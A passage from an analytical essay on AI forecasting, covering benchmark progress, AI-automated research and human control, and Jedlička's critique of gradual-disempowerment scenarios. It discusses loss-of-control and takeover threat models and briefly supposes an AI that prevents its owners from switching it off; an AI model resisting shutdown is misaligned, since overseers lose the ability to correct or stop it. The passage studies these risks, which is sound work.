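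The jump on ARC-AGI-3 partly reflects how people choose benchmarks. A new test is most interesting if current models fail it and humans don't, so scores usually start near zero. The difference between Astra's two scores shows that the setup can matter about as much as the model. The freelance projects are closer to ordinary work, and on them the best model still fell short of a professional more than half the time. That fits Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks, but if the gap keeps closing this quickly, institutions will not have much time to adapt.

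### If AI did the research without people

According to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the results. Technological growth would therefore still stop without people, as Elias observed. If AI took over these jobs too, human control might seem to change little, since nobody fully directs technological growth now.

A large research project currently needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who can quit, strike, leak documents or sign open letters. Such actions rarely stop a project, but managers have to take them into account. A company whose AI did the research would need far fewer people to agree. Its owners might even have more control over the work than before, because switching off a data centre is easier than persuading thousands of scientists to stop. But the owners would have to be willing to switch it off, and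 the AI would have to be unable or unwilling to prevent them.

Automation could also remove a limit on the pace of progress. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which found that research productivity, roughly the progress each researcher makes, halves about every 13 years. They see this as a reason to expect slower growth. But total progress is productivity multiplied by research effort, so it stays steady if effort grows by about 5.5% a year, enough to double every 13 years. Countries have managed that by training more scientists, which they can't do forever. Companies can add AI researchers as quickly as they can get computing power. If AI research effort doubled every year, it would grow about 8,000-fold in the time that productivity halved once.

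That comparison is too generous to AI because the 13-year figure isn't fixed. Productivity falls as people use up the easier ideas, and faster research would use them up faster. Experiments also take time, and some need chips or laboratories that thinking can't replace. But the time it takes to raise and train new researchers would no longer limit growth.

People would also have less time to notice mistakes, which would weaken Collingridge's remedy. If AI produced a year's worth of research in a week, people might have to rely on other AI to interpret it.

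But AI that did research without people would still depend on them for power, metals and repairs, so it makes sense that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave robots and chip production their own rows. Even at a company that had reached the Automated Coder milestone, people would still decide what to build and pay for it. People could therefore lose control in stages, and would probably stop being able to follow the research well before they stopped being able to cut off its electricity.

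### Backlash and its limits as a forecast

Some scenarios describe a loss of control so slow that there is no single moment to resist. In the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer need to serve them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related scenario in which many smaller harms build up until society collapses.

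Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios are mostly passive. According to Jedlička, the scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that could hold it back, such as strikes, new parties, boycotts or revolts. Jedlička calls this technological determinism by method, because the scenarios rely on technical momentum instead of explaining what people would do. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

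Jedlička also thinks AI will develop differently in different places, as past technologies did. Britain adopted a standard railway gauge through an act of Parliament in 1846, while the United States adopted one largely because the Union won the Civil War. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could likewise lead AI to develop differently. Jedlička considers *AI 2027* more realistic in this respect because it includes rivalry between the United States and China.

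The most original part of the critique is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. This change could come first and prevent the technological singularity. It hasn't happened yet. The companies themselves have called for slowing AI because of what they expect, but those calls have hardly changed its course so far.

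The mechanisms Jedlička describes could either help or hinder AI. People may defend AI because they grow attached to AI companions, or fight it because they feel that it restricts their freedom. A revolt may stop AI or give a government an excuse to crush the opposition. Jedlička does not say how strong each mechanism is or when one would outweigh the others, and admits that the paper offers no systematic way to build a scenario. Jedlička also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Almost any outcome would fit, so the critique is a good reason to widen the range of forecasts but not to shift them in a particular direction.

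The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Jedlička acknowledges that the loom-breakers did little to slow the spread of looms. Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolt, but they thought security forces equipped with AI would probably contain it. Past rulers needed soldiers and workers who might change sides, but a government with enough capable machines might not need them.

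Even a successful backlash would not necessarily put anyone in control, because it could change the course of AI in ways people had not chosen. A panic after an AI disaster, for example, might shut down the laboratories in one country, drive their researchers to another and leave the most reckless company in the lead.
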